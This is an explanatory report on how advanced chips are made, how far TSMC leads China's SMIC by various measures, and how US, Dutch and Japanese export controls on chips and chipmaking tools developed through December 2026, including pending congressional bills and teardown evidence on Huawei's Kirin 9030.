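# How far ahead TSMC and Intel are in chipmaking, how long that may last, and what it means for export controls on China

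## How are the most advanced chips made, and what do the export controls restrict?

A computer chip is a piece of silicon carrying a circuit built from transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on and off. The most advanced chips hold tens of billions of transistors or more. Only three companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, make chips at or near that level, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them. China's chipmakers are some way behind. Since 2019 the United States, joined by the Netherlands and Japan, has restricted which chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies may buy. The aim is to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence and military computing, and to keep the gap from shrinking. Officials often state the gap in years, which is hard to interpret without knowing how chips are made and what the controls restrict.

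### From design to package

Making an advanced chip starts at a design company. Nvidia, the American firm whose processors train and run much of the world's AI, owns no chip factory, and neither do Apple or AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Their engineers lay out the circuit with specialised software and send the result as a very large data file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For each layer of the chip, technicians use the file to make a photomask, a plate bearing that layer's pattern.

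The factory, which the industry calls a fab, starts with a wafer, a disc of pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film and then with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the photoresist. A developing fluid washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine removes the film it had covered, leaving the pattern in the remaining film. Other machines implant atoms that alter how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and inspect the result. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip takes dozens of layers and more than a thousand steps, and a wafer spends about three months in the fab.

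A speck of dust or a slight misalignment at any step can ruin a chip. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield, and defects reduce it far more for large chips than for small ones. In a simple model where defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a chip of area A has none is e^(−A×D). With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90 per cent of phone chips of one square centimetre have no defects, but only 45 per cent of AI processors of eight square centimetres do. If the defect rate triples, those shares fall to 74 per cent and 9 per cent. A wafer also has room for only about sixty of the AI processors. Designers reduce the losses by building in spare circuits, so that a chip with a flaw or two can still be sold. Even so, a fab that makes phone chips with a good yield may struggle to make AI chips on the same process.

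After the wafer leaves the fab, a saw cuts it into separate chips, and a packaging plant mounts and connects them. Packaging used to be the low-cost end of chipmaking, but it has become a separate bottleneck for AI because AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. A single chip can be no larger than the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so manufacturers now join several chips in one package. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the company's October 2026 earnings call that it was mass-producing packages five times the exposure area and developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report with a transcript of the call.

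### Why finer printing matters

Smaller transistors fit closer together and usually need less energy to switch, so a chip of the same size can do more work and a data centre can do more calculation with the same electricity. Engineers compare manufacturing processes by transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. However, density varies with the kind of circuit, and companies quote it for circuits that make their processes look better.

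Each new generation of manufacturing process is called a node. TSMC sells N3 and N2, Intel sells 18A, and the press calls these "3-nanometre", "2-nanometre" and "1.8-nanometre" chips. The numbers once matched a real dimension of the transistor but no longer do. On a "2-nanometre" chip, neighbouring transistor gates are tens of nanometres apart. Two companies' nodes with the same number can differ in density, speed and yield, so checking a claim that a Chinese firm has reached "5 nanometres" requires examining the chip itself.

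The fineness of the pattern a lithography machine can print depends mostly on the wavelength of its light. The smallest half-pitch, or half the distance from one line to the next, is usually calculated as k × λ / NA. λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a factor for the rest of the process, with a physical lower limit of 0.25. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. The best of them print through a film of water, which raises NA to 1.35, and reach a half-pitch of about 38 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines have an NA of only 0.33, but because they use light of 13.5 nanometres, they reach a half-pitch of about 13 nanometres, roughly a third of the DUV figure.

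The industry took decades to master that shorter wavelength. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by striking about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a glowing plasma. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells such machines. A chipmaker without EUV can still make fine patterns with DUV by printing, depositing and etching a layer several times (multi-patterning), but this adds steps, takes longer and lowers yield.

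### The companies

TSMC, founded in 1987, makes chips for other companies and designs none of its own, so designers can give it their plans without helping a rival. Samsung of South Korea runs a foundry alongside its larger memory chip business. Intel led the industry for decades while making almost entirely its own designs, and now seeks foundry customers as well. China's largest foundry is SMIC, in Shanghai. Its most important customer for advanced chips is Huawei, a telecommunications company in Shenzhen that designs phone processors and the Ascend AI chips.

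Chipmakers buy their manufacturing tools from other companies. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies the lithography machines, including most of the advanced DUV ones, while Nikon and Canon of Japan make older types. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, lead in machines that deposit and etch films, and KLA, also American, leads in machines that inspect wafers for defects. Tokyo Electron of Japan dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it. Every leading-edge fab depends on tools from all three countries, which gives American export controls much of their reach.

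### TSMC at the end of 2026

The commonly quoted figure for TSMC's share of leading-edge chipmaking, about 90 per cent, comes from outside the company. According to the best-known count of this kind, published in 2021 by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity in 2019 for logic chips (which calculate, rather than store data) below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8 per cent. Those figures cover all of Taiwan, not just TSMC, and Intel has since started advanced processes of its own. It is safe to say that TSMC has most of the leading edge, but a precise share for 2026 would depend on which processes are counted.

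TSMC discloses more about the processes themselves. N2, its newest node in production, entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. By July 2026 it brought in about 3 per cent of the company's wafer revenue, before any finished product containing N2 chips had shipped, as 台灣產經新聞網's *台積電 1.4 奈米製程將如期於 2028 年量產* (2026) reported. In the same article, a TSMC executive says customers' trial production runs on N2 are four times the number for N3. The next node, A16, moves the power-supply wiring to the back of the wafer. In 2025 TSMC told investors to expect volume production of A16 in the second half of 2026.

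TSMC said in July 2026 that its next full generation, A14, would enter commercial production in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). In October, Wei repeated that date and put trial production in 2027. Two further versions, A13 and A12, should follow in 2029. These dates are TSMC's own plans and could slip. Wei added that a new node now takes five to seven years to go from development through factory construction to high-volume output, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). That figure will be a useful benchmark later, because it is how long the most experienced chipmaker needs when it can buy any tool it wants.

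TSMC is also adding factories on a scale few other companies could afford. It took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 张 reported that it was keeping to its plan to invest between $60 billion and $64 billion over the year. Wei said nearly 25 construction projects were under way. For customers and governments that care about the number of chips as well as their quality, this spending matters as much as the next node.

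### Controls on chips and controls on tools

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods that need a licence for export to certain destinations. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. Under the foreign direct product rule, a company outside the United States may also need an American licence if it makes its goods with American technology, software or equipment. Almost every fab uses American equipment, so the rule covers TSMC and Samsung too.

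A control on chips keeps finished products, such as Nvidia processors, out of Chinese data centres. It works immediately, but its effect depends on the gap between what Nvidia sells and what Chinese companies can make now. If Huawei could get equally good chips from SMIC in the same numbers, Nvidia would lose its sales in China and the ban would deny China little. Rules that stop TSMC from manufacturing Huawei's designs are also controls on chips, because they deny Huawei chips made in a better factory.

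Controls on tools take effect more slowly than controls on chips. A fab keeps the machines it already owns, so a ban on new ones changes little in this year's production. The ban affects what China can make in five or ten years, and it is meant to prolong the lead that the chip controls depend on. How well it works depends on how far ASML and the American and Japanese toolmakers are ahead of their Chinese competitors. If TSMC fell behind Samsung, the ban on EUV machines would work as well as before, provided that no Chinese company could build one.

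### The rules from 2019 to 2024

The US government allowed most of this trade until 2018. American exports of chipmaking tools to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report that traces the American rules chronologically up to September 2025.

The turning point came in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The most consequential control on chipmaking tools came the same year, when the Dutch government, after US pressure, let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC lapse. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

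In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to firms that use American technology to make chips for Huawei, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. In December it added SMIC to the Entity List, but the restrictions applied only to technology for nodes below 10 nanometres, not to technology for 14 nanometres and above. BIS also kept granting licences, reportedly for more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021.

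Until October 2022, the rules targeted named companies. BIS then introduced controls on China as a whole, covering both advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the tools for making advanced chips in China. Within weeks Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for China that stayed under the limit by exchanging data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800, a version of the H100 slowed in the same way, followed in March 2023. Meanwhile, the US government negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, which introduced their own tool controls in 2023.

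The rules of October 2023 closed the gap that Nvidia had used. They set limits on a chip's "total processing performance", roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and on its "performance density", which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip needs a licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds. However, the H20 kept very fast memory, which a chip needs most when running a finished AI model.

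In December 2024 BIS added HBM to the controls and placed 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. It also restricted tools that work for both old and new nodes, as well as DUV equipment and techniques for multi-patterning. By then the rules covered not only EUV machines but also the older machines a chipmaker might try to use instead.

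According to the Congressional Research Service, the controls still did not cover tools and technology for mature nodes, materials, staff training, open-source technology or computing power rented from third parties. The Entity List applies only to the organisations it names, and ChangXin Memory Technologies, the company leading China's effort to make HBM, was not on it when the Service published its report.

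### Tightening and loosening, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and would have limited how much AI computing power most of them could import. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. After that, the administration both tightened and loosened the rules for chips, often alongside trade talks.

That spring BIS required a licence for the H20. In August it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on condition that the government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. This raised a legal question because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging fees for licences. BIS also began requiring licences for chip-design software in May, but lifted the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets.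 BIS was less flexible on chipmaking tools. In September it withdrew, with effect from the end of the year, the standing permission that had let the two Korean memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, bring American equipment into their Chinese factories.

The largest loosening came with the H200, a relative of the H100 with more and faster memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and the Commerce Department wrote this into a rule in January 2026. Applications for chips up to about the H200's level would now get case-by-case review, whereas BIS had previously presumed refusal. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes a separate mechanism that secures the government a 25 per cent fee. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure used in the 2023 rules, more than six times the H20's score.

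China thus gained formal access to a far better chip than any Nvidia had been free to sell it since 2023, but sales were small at first. The government granted licences in May 2026, and Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which score around 36,000, remained off limits.

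### The bills in Congress

The executive branch made all of these rules and can change them without a vote in Congress, though two bills would limit that power.

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. The committee advanced it the following month, as w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026) reported. Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Senate version in April with co-sponsors from both parties. In June, Mast proposed adding a version of the act to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

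The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would write the three performance thresholds set in 2023 into law and add a fourth for the speed of memory and connections, which the H20 would exceed. BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence for such a chip at least 30 days before approving it, along with certifications that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services and that the sale will not reduce the American advantage in total installed computing power. Because the second certification depends on total computing power, a large enough order could fail it even if the chips were well behind the best.

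The Senate text would also cancel every existing licence. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Department had given Congress a national AI strategy. The bill sets the threshold for a higher class of "restricted" chips at a score of 21,000, the ceiling in the January rule, or at a density of 21 for chips that score at least 1,600. The H200 is below both thresholds, but Blackwell is not. For chips that first came to market after January 1, 2026, the bill uses the much lower 2023 thresholds. BIS could not adjust any of these numbers until two years after the strategy appeared, so the permitted level would stay the same while Nvidia's products, and possibly Huawei's, improved.

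The Chip Security Act, sponsored in the Senate by Republican Tom Cotton, addresses smuggling. It would require advanced chips for export to have a mechanism that can verify their location, and exporters would have to notify the government if a chip strayed from its destination or was tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. An amendment that the U.S. House (2026) received in June would also have the Commerce Department recommend where it could relax controls for chips with such mechanisms. Industry groups object that foreign customers will stop trusting American products if they believe the U.S. government is involved in them, Roll Call reported.

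Both bills now depend on the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the $1.15 trillion defence policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. So does a third measure, the MATCH Act, which would press allied governments to adopt American limits on tools. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the defence bill in July over the war in Iran, and a week later the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions at a Senate hearing about the diversion of chips to China, and support for the three measures grew. The House then included all three in its final text, dated December 8 (U.S. House, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*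 (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the package's Overwatch Act is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and described the controls as still on track to pass within days.

That forecast proved wrong overnight. *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reported on December 9 that the House and the Senate had failed to agree on a compromise and had introduced different versions of the defence bill. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026), called the move unprecedented and could not establish why the two chambers had split or how they would reconcile their texts. As of December 9, 2026, none of the three chip measures is law, and the executive's rules, including case-by-case licences for the H200, remain in force.

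## What does it mean to say that TSMC is ten years ahead?

The ten-year figure comes from an exchange in Taiwan's parliament on 30 September 2024, reported in *China is 10 years behind Taiwan on chips* (Shan, 2024). Wu Pei-yi, a legislator from the governing party, asked Wu Cheng-wen, the minister who heads the National Science and Technology Council, whether a press report was right to put Taiwan's lead over China in chipmaking at only three years. The minister doubted it and said TSMC "should be at least 10 years ahead", particularly now that it had advanced to 2-nanometre chips.

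That account gives no other reason. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* cites the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News for the other half of the comparison, that China could barely produce 7-nanometre chips. Neither account cites a study for the ten-year figure or explains what Wu was counting. In Taiwan News's version, Wu spoke of a TSMC process that would soon reach 2 nanometres, and volume production began more than a year later. Wu was therefore comparing TSMC's next process with one that SMIC was already using commercially.

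### Where the three years came from

The legislator's figure came from a teardown, in which engineers open a device and examine its chips. Nikkei Asia's *China’s chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows* reported on work by TechanaLye, a Tokyo firm that takes apart about a hundred devices a year. Its chief executive, Hiroharu Shimizu, compared the main processors of two Huawei phones. SMIC made the Kirin 9010, from a phone released in April 2024, on its 7-nanometre process, and the chip measured 118.4 square millimetres. TSMC made the Kirin 9000, from a 2021 phone, on its 5-nanometre process, and that chip measured 107.8 square millimetres. The two performed about equally, so SMIC in 2024 seemed to be where TSMC had been three years earlier.

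Nikkei Asia said the three-year estimate was based only on the performance of chips that had shipped, and that a difference in yield remained. It also gave part of the credit to Huawei's designers, who had matched a 5-nanometre chip on a coarser process. The estimate therefore reflects both design and manufacturing. It is also slightly low, because the Kirin 9000 first appeared in 2020, as Tom's Hardware noted.

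But iFixit's *Huawei’s Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China’s Semiconductor Ambitions* took the same chip as a sign that SMIC had slowed down, because it was still a 7-nanometre chip and very close to the one Huawei had released the year before. iFixit still expected SMIC to reach an equivalent of TSMC's N5 by the end of 2024 or soon after, which did not happen.

Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, defends the same approach as Shimizu. He argues that the computing performance of the finished system matters, not the manufacturing method, and puts Chinese logic chips at the equivalent of 7 and 5 nanometres, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). Performance is a fair test for someone buying a phone, but it is too generous as a test of a factory, because a company can make up for an older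 process with cleverer design, a larger chip or more electricity, none of which brings its factory closer to TSMC's.

### What a gap in years can measure

The same-node lag is the time between the leader's first volume production of a given kind of chip and the follower's, so it can be calculated once both dates are known. A long lag does not necessarily mean that the follower lacks the technology. In November 2024 Wu told legislators that TSMC would start 2-nanometre production in the United States in "more or less" 2028, three years after Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to launch 2nm process in U.S. in 'more or less' 2028* (2024). TSMC's American factories would therefore have a same-node lag of three years behind its Taiwanese ones.

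Catch-up time is a forecast. It can mean how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position (a fixed target) or to draw level while the leader keeps advancing (a moving target). Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, said that Taiwan was at least five years ahead in semiconductors and that China might "catch up in a decade or two", while noting that people had said the same a decade earlier. The two figures are consistent because the five years are a lag and the decade or two is a catch-up time.

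The volume gap is the difference in how many comparable working chips each side can make in a year, and a ratio expresses it better than a number of years. If a follower matches the leader's chip exactly but processes a tenth as many wafers and gets half the yield, it makes one chip for every twenty of the leader's. It has caught up on the same-node measure, but a government worried about data centres would see little change.

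The final kind of lag is in tools. SMIC makes its best chips largely on imported machines, so the position of China's chipmakers is a poor guide to that of its toolmakers. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, a 2024 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cited a commentator who thought Chinese toolmakers might be as many as five generations behind. According to *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), China had reportedly begun mass production of its own immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water, by September 2026. ASML was selling such machines by the mid-2000s, which makes the lag about twenty years. *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) also separates the gap in chips from the gap in tools.

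The press often misreads the specifications of chipmaking tools. Shortly before Wu spoke, China's industry ministry listed a new domestic DUV machine, which Shan's article said could make chips "as small as 8 nanometers". In the ministry's list, 8 nanometres was the alignment error between one layer and the next, and the finest detail the machine could print was 65 nanometres.

### The other estimates

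Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in April 2021 that China had spent tens of billions of dollars on subsidies over twenty years and was "still five years behind TSMC" in manufacturing. He put China one to two years behind the United States and Taiwan in logic chip design, according to Slashdot's *TSMC Founder Says China's Semiconductor Industry Still Five Years Behind*, which quotes the South China Morning Post. Chang had retired by then but was hardly neutral, and in the same speech he urged Taiwan to defend its lead. Even so, his estimate of the manufacturing gap is half of Wu's.

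In August 2024, a month before Wu's answer, ITIF also estimated the gap at about five years for high-volume manufacturing of leading-edge logic chips. ITIF wants Americans to take Chinese innovation more seriously, so it had no reason to exaggerate the gap. It quoted Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a Canadian chip analysis firm, as saying that Chinese companies had been two generations behind ten years earlier and five years earlier, and still were. They had advanced a long way in that decade, but so had TSMC. In the same study, ITIF reported analysts' view that the features of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone were within 18 to 24 months of competitors' versions. ITIF's figure of five generations was for the machines needed to make chips, so both could be right.

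ITIF was arguing against Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, who had spoken of a ten-year gap at Davos that January. Asked when China would catch up with the frontier, Gelsinger said that export policies had set a floor for China at 10 to 7 nanometres, while Intel and others were racing to get below 2. He called this "a sustainable ten-year gap with the export policies" then in place (World Economic Forum, 2024). He argued that a leading-edge factory needs ASML's machines, mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and chemicals from Japan, and that China would have to replace all of them. Intel gained from Western industrial policy, and Gelsinger called for a second American subsidy act in the same session.

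In July 2024, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that China was a decade behind the United States in chip technology, as Lim (2024) reported in *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology*. In December, he put the gap at ten to fifteen years in an interview with the Dutch newspaper NRC. In the machine translation quoted by Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking*, Fouquet said that because of the ban on EUV exports "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West", and added that the ban really had an effect. He was predicting the effect of the ban, but the Tom's Hardware headline presented the lag as a current fact. TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China’s Chip-Making to Lag* (2024) kept the causal link. China accounted for about a quarter of ASML's sales in 2023, Lim reported, and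 Washington was pressing for limits on its older machines too, so Fouquet had a commercial reason to say that the existing ban was already working well.

Gelsinger's estimate of ten years and Fouquet's of ten to fifteen both assume that the export controls stay in place, so neither is evidence that China would be a decade behind without the controls.

Two Taiwanese forecasts from 2025 are easy to confuse with Wu's claim. Chuang and Chan's *TSMC to maintain lead for next 5 to 10 years* reports that Yeh Chun-hsien, the minister for national development, expected TSMC to keep its lead for another five to ten years. TVBS News' *TSMC to maintain dominance for next decade, expert says* (2025) reports that Chiang Shang-yi, who has worked for both TSMC and SMIC, predicted another decade of dominance. Both men were forecasting how long TSMC would stay ahead, which could be ten years even if its lead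 were only one year.

The newest estimates come from people who have examined the chips. SMIC's latest process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* mocked the excitement about it, noting that TechInsights had judged SMIC to be four years behind in 2023 and now judged it to be six. A teardown published in June 2026 by the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performed like a leading Android phone from three years earlier. Estimates of three and six years were therefore both still current in 2026. As in 2024, the smaller number is for the performance of a phone chip and the larger one is for the process used to make it.

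### What the production dates show

Of these measures, only the same-node lag can be calculated without a forecast or inside knowledge of SMIC's factories. The dates below run to December 2026.

| TSMC process | First volume production | Closest SMIC process | First known in a phone | Same-node lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | N+2 | August 2023 | about 5 years |
| N6, a refinement of N7 | 2020 | N+3 | late 2025 | about 5 years |
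| N5 | 2020 | none yet | – | over 6 years so far |
| N3 | end of 2022 | none yet | – | about 4 years so far |
| N2 | end of 2025 | none yet | – | about 1 year so far |

Which processes count as comparable is a matter of judgement. For the first row, SemiAnalysis called N+2 a true 7-nanometre process in density, similar to TSMC's of 2018, and Tom's Hardware subtracted the dates and got the same five-year gap. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in the second row, and SemiAnalysis matched its density to N6. The third row has no SMIC match for N5 yet because TechInsights found N+3 "substantially less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to Reuters' *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* (2025).

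These dates are approximate. TSMC announces when volume production begins, whereas outsiders date SMIC's processes from the phones that contain the chips, which SMIC must have started making some months earlier. This may overstate SMIC's lag by up to half a year. The estimate depends more on which SMIC process is compared with TSMC's N7. SMIC used an earlier, less dense 7-nanometre process, N+1, to make a bitcoin-mining chip that shipped in 2021. Counting N+1 as the match for N7 would cut the lag to three years, but the mining chip was small and simple, so it is weak evidence of what SMIC could then make in volume.

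The open rows, for nodes SMIC has not yet matched, give only a minimum lag. If SMIC matched N5 tomorrow, its lag for that node would be about six and a half years, compared with five for N7. By this measure, SMIC has fallen further behind since 2023, and TechInsights' estimates also show the lag growing.

An estimate of the gap also depends on its date. When SMIC's N+2 process appeared in August 2023, it matched one that TSMC had introduced five years earlier. When Wu spoke thirteen months later, N+2 was still SMIC's best process, and TSMC's equivalent was more than six years old. The gap grows by a year every year until the follower launches a new process, then drops, so an estimate made just after a Chinese launch will show a smaller gap than one made just before.

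A lag of two generations is also longer in years than it used to be, because TSMC's nodes now come further apart. TSMC took about four and a half years to go from N7 to N3, and about five and a half to go from N5 to N2, each a move of two full nodes. Hutcheson's "two generations" could therefore stay true for a long time while the lag in years grew.

### How five years can become ten, or never

Suppose the follower is five years behind, and let r be its speed relative to the leader's. If r is 2, the follower makes as much progress in one year as the leader made in two. It reaches the leader's present position in 5/r years. Catching up takes 5/(r − 1) years, because the leader keeps advancing and the gap shrinks by only r − 1 years each year. If r is 1 or less, the follower never catches up.

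| Follower's speed (r) | Years to reach the leader's present position | Years to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | never; the gap grows |
| 1 | 5 | never; the gap stays at 5 years |
| 1.25 | 4 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |

Ten years appears twice in this table, for two different outcomes. A follower that starts five years behind and moves at half the leader's speed needs ten years to reach the leader's current position, and by then it is ten years behind. A follower that starts at the same point but moves at 1.5 times the leader's speed needs ten years to draw level. "China needs ten years" could mean either, though China would be advancing three times as fast in the second case as in the first.

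Wu's own comparison allows a rough test of which is closer to the truth. Going from a 7-nanometre process to a 2-nanometre one takes three full steps (N7 to N5, N5 to N3, and N3 to N2), which TSMC completed in about seven and a half years. SMIC had its equivalent of N7 in August 2023. Ten years from Wu's answer is September 2034, and if SMIC matches N2 then, it will have averaged about three years and eight months a step. By December 2026 it had spent three years and four months on the first step without finishing it. If it has no equivalent of N5 by the spring of 2027, it will be behind that pace.

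This assumes a steady pace, but China's progress could be slower or faster. Later steps are harder without EUV, and *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that experts think further advances without it are unlikely to make economic sense. A working Chinese EUV machine would change that assessment. Even without EUV, industry experts thought SMIC could develop 5- and 3-nanometre-class processes within about five years, Tom's Hardware reported in 2024. At that rate, SMIC could match N2 by the early 2030s, a few years before Wu's decade is up.

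Catching up with TSMC is much harder. If A14 arrives in 2028 as planned and later generations follow every three years or so, TSMC will be two or three generations beyond N2 by 2034. SMIC would then have to advance five or six generations in eleven years, or about one every two years. TSMC, which could buy any machine it wanted, managed that pace between N7 and N5 but has since slowed down.

### When "a decade" is defensible

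Ten years is a cautious minimum for how long China needs to catch up with TSMC, as long as the controls on tools hold. It is a plausible but unproven estimate of how long SMIC needs to match N2, and SMIC's progress on an N5 equivalent over the next year or so will be good evidence either way. China will need more than ten years to catch up in lithography tools.

Wu spoke in the present tense, though, so most listeners would take the sentence to mean that China now makes what TSMC made ten years ago. In that sense it was wrong, because TSMC was making 20-nanometre chips ten years before Wu spoke, and SMIC had long since passed that point. The dates support a lag of five to six years in 2024 and about six years now. A phone buyer comparing finished products would put it nearer three. For AI chips, a lag in years is inadequate without the volume gap, because the number of good chips SMIC can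 deliver matters most.

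## What can China's chipmakers produce now, how well and in what numbers?

SMIC's N+3, the third version of its 7-nanometre technology, is the most advanced process in volume production in China. SMIC uses it to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, which Lee notes was China's most advanced chip at its launch. Engineers can judge the quality of the process directly by cutting up a phone chip. The number of good chips is harder to establish because SMIC does not publish it, and outsiders' estimates differ by a factor of three.

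### Inside the Kirin 9030

The most detailed public account is Ahmad and Wagner (2026), *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* Their team at SemiAnalysis cut thin slices from the chip and photographed them with a transmission electron microscope. Some slices ran across the fins, the ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current, and others across the gates that switch the current on and off. They then did the same with the MediaTek Helio G99, which TSMC makes on N6 for phones that cost about $100.

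The G99 and the Kirin are well matched for comparing manufacturing, though the G99 is a fifth of the Kirin's size and the two aren't comparable as products. TSMC's N6 and SMIC's N+3 both grew out of 7-nanometre processes, but only TSMC could buy any machine it wanted. The measurements come from a handful of cuts through features a few nanometres wide, so the differences between the chips are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

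N+3 is slightly denser, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million for N6. The team calculated both figures from the size of two standard circuit blocks, a simple logic gate (weighted at 60 per cent) and a storage element (40 per cent). Designers build most of a chip from rows of such blocks, called cells. The transistor gates are 57 nanometres apart on both chips, but SMIC's cells are 228 nanometres tall and TSMC's are 240. That 5 per cent difference in height accounts for the whole difference in density. SMIC's fins are also taller and narrower than TSMC's, which normally lets a transistor carry more current and switch off more cleanly.

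TechInsights, which competes with SemiAnalysis in chip teardowns, had examined the chip independently. In its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, it reported that N+3 was well short of commercial 5-nanometre processes, though clearly denser than N+2. Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis put TSMC's N5, introduced in 2020, at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which makes N+3 about 18 per cent less dense.

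### The metal-pitch headline

Metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next, and chipmakers usually quote it for the lowest and finest layer of wiring. It is 32.5 nanometres in the Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes, and 36 in Panther Lake, Intel's newest laptop processor, made on its 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner use this comparison in their title but call it true but cherry-picked. Because a finer pitch normally goes with a more advanced process, the comparison could suggest that SMIC has overtaken Intel.

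The lowest wiring layer only connects transistors within a cell. Two layers up, where the wires start to run between cells, SMIC's pitch is 40 nanometres, the same as on TSMC's N6. SMIC also gained little density from the finer wires in its lowest layer. It fits five of them between the power lines of each cell, while N6 has four, so its cells are only 5 per cent shorter than TSMC's even though the pitch is 19 per cent tighter.

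Intel has less need for such a tight pitch because 18A runs its power wiring along the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. The process allows a pitch of 32 nanometres, but Intel built Panther Lake mostly from larger, faster cells that do not use it. N+3's transistor density is 38 per cent lower than that of 18A with its densest cells. SMIC also pays more for its fine wires, because it needs quadruple patterning for a layer that TSMC can make on N6 with double patterning.

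### Speed and power

The performance figures in the teardown come from benchmarks that independent testers ran on finished phones, so they reflect Huawei's design as well as SMIC's process. The Kirin's fastest core draws about 4.5 watts. The low-power core in Apple's current chips is 20 per cent faster on integer calculations and draws 1 watt, so it does more than five times as much calculation for the same energy.

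Older Apple chips are a better guide to how much SMIC's process limits Huawei's chips. The main core of the M1, which TSMC began making on N5 in 2020, uses about the same power as the main core of Huawei's Kirin and is 57 per cent faster, because it does 35 per cent more work in each clock cycle and its clock is about 16 per cent faster. Work per cycle depends mainly on the chip's design, although a denser process gives designers more transistors to use. Apple's newer M5 is 2.7 times as fast as the Kirin.

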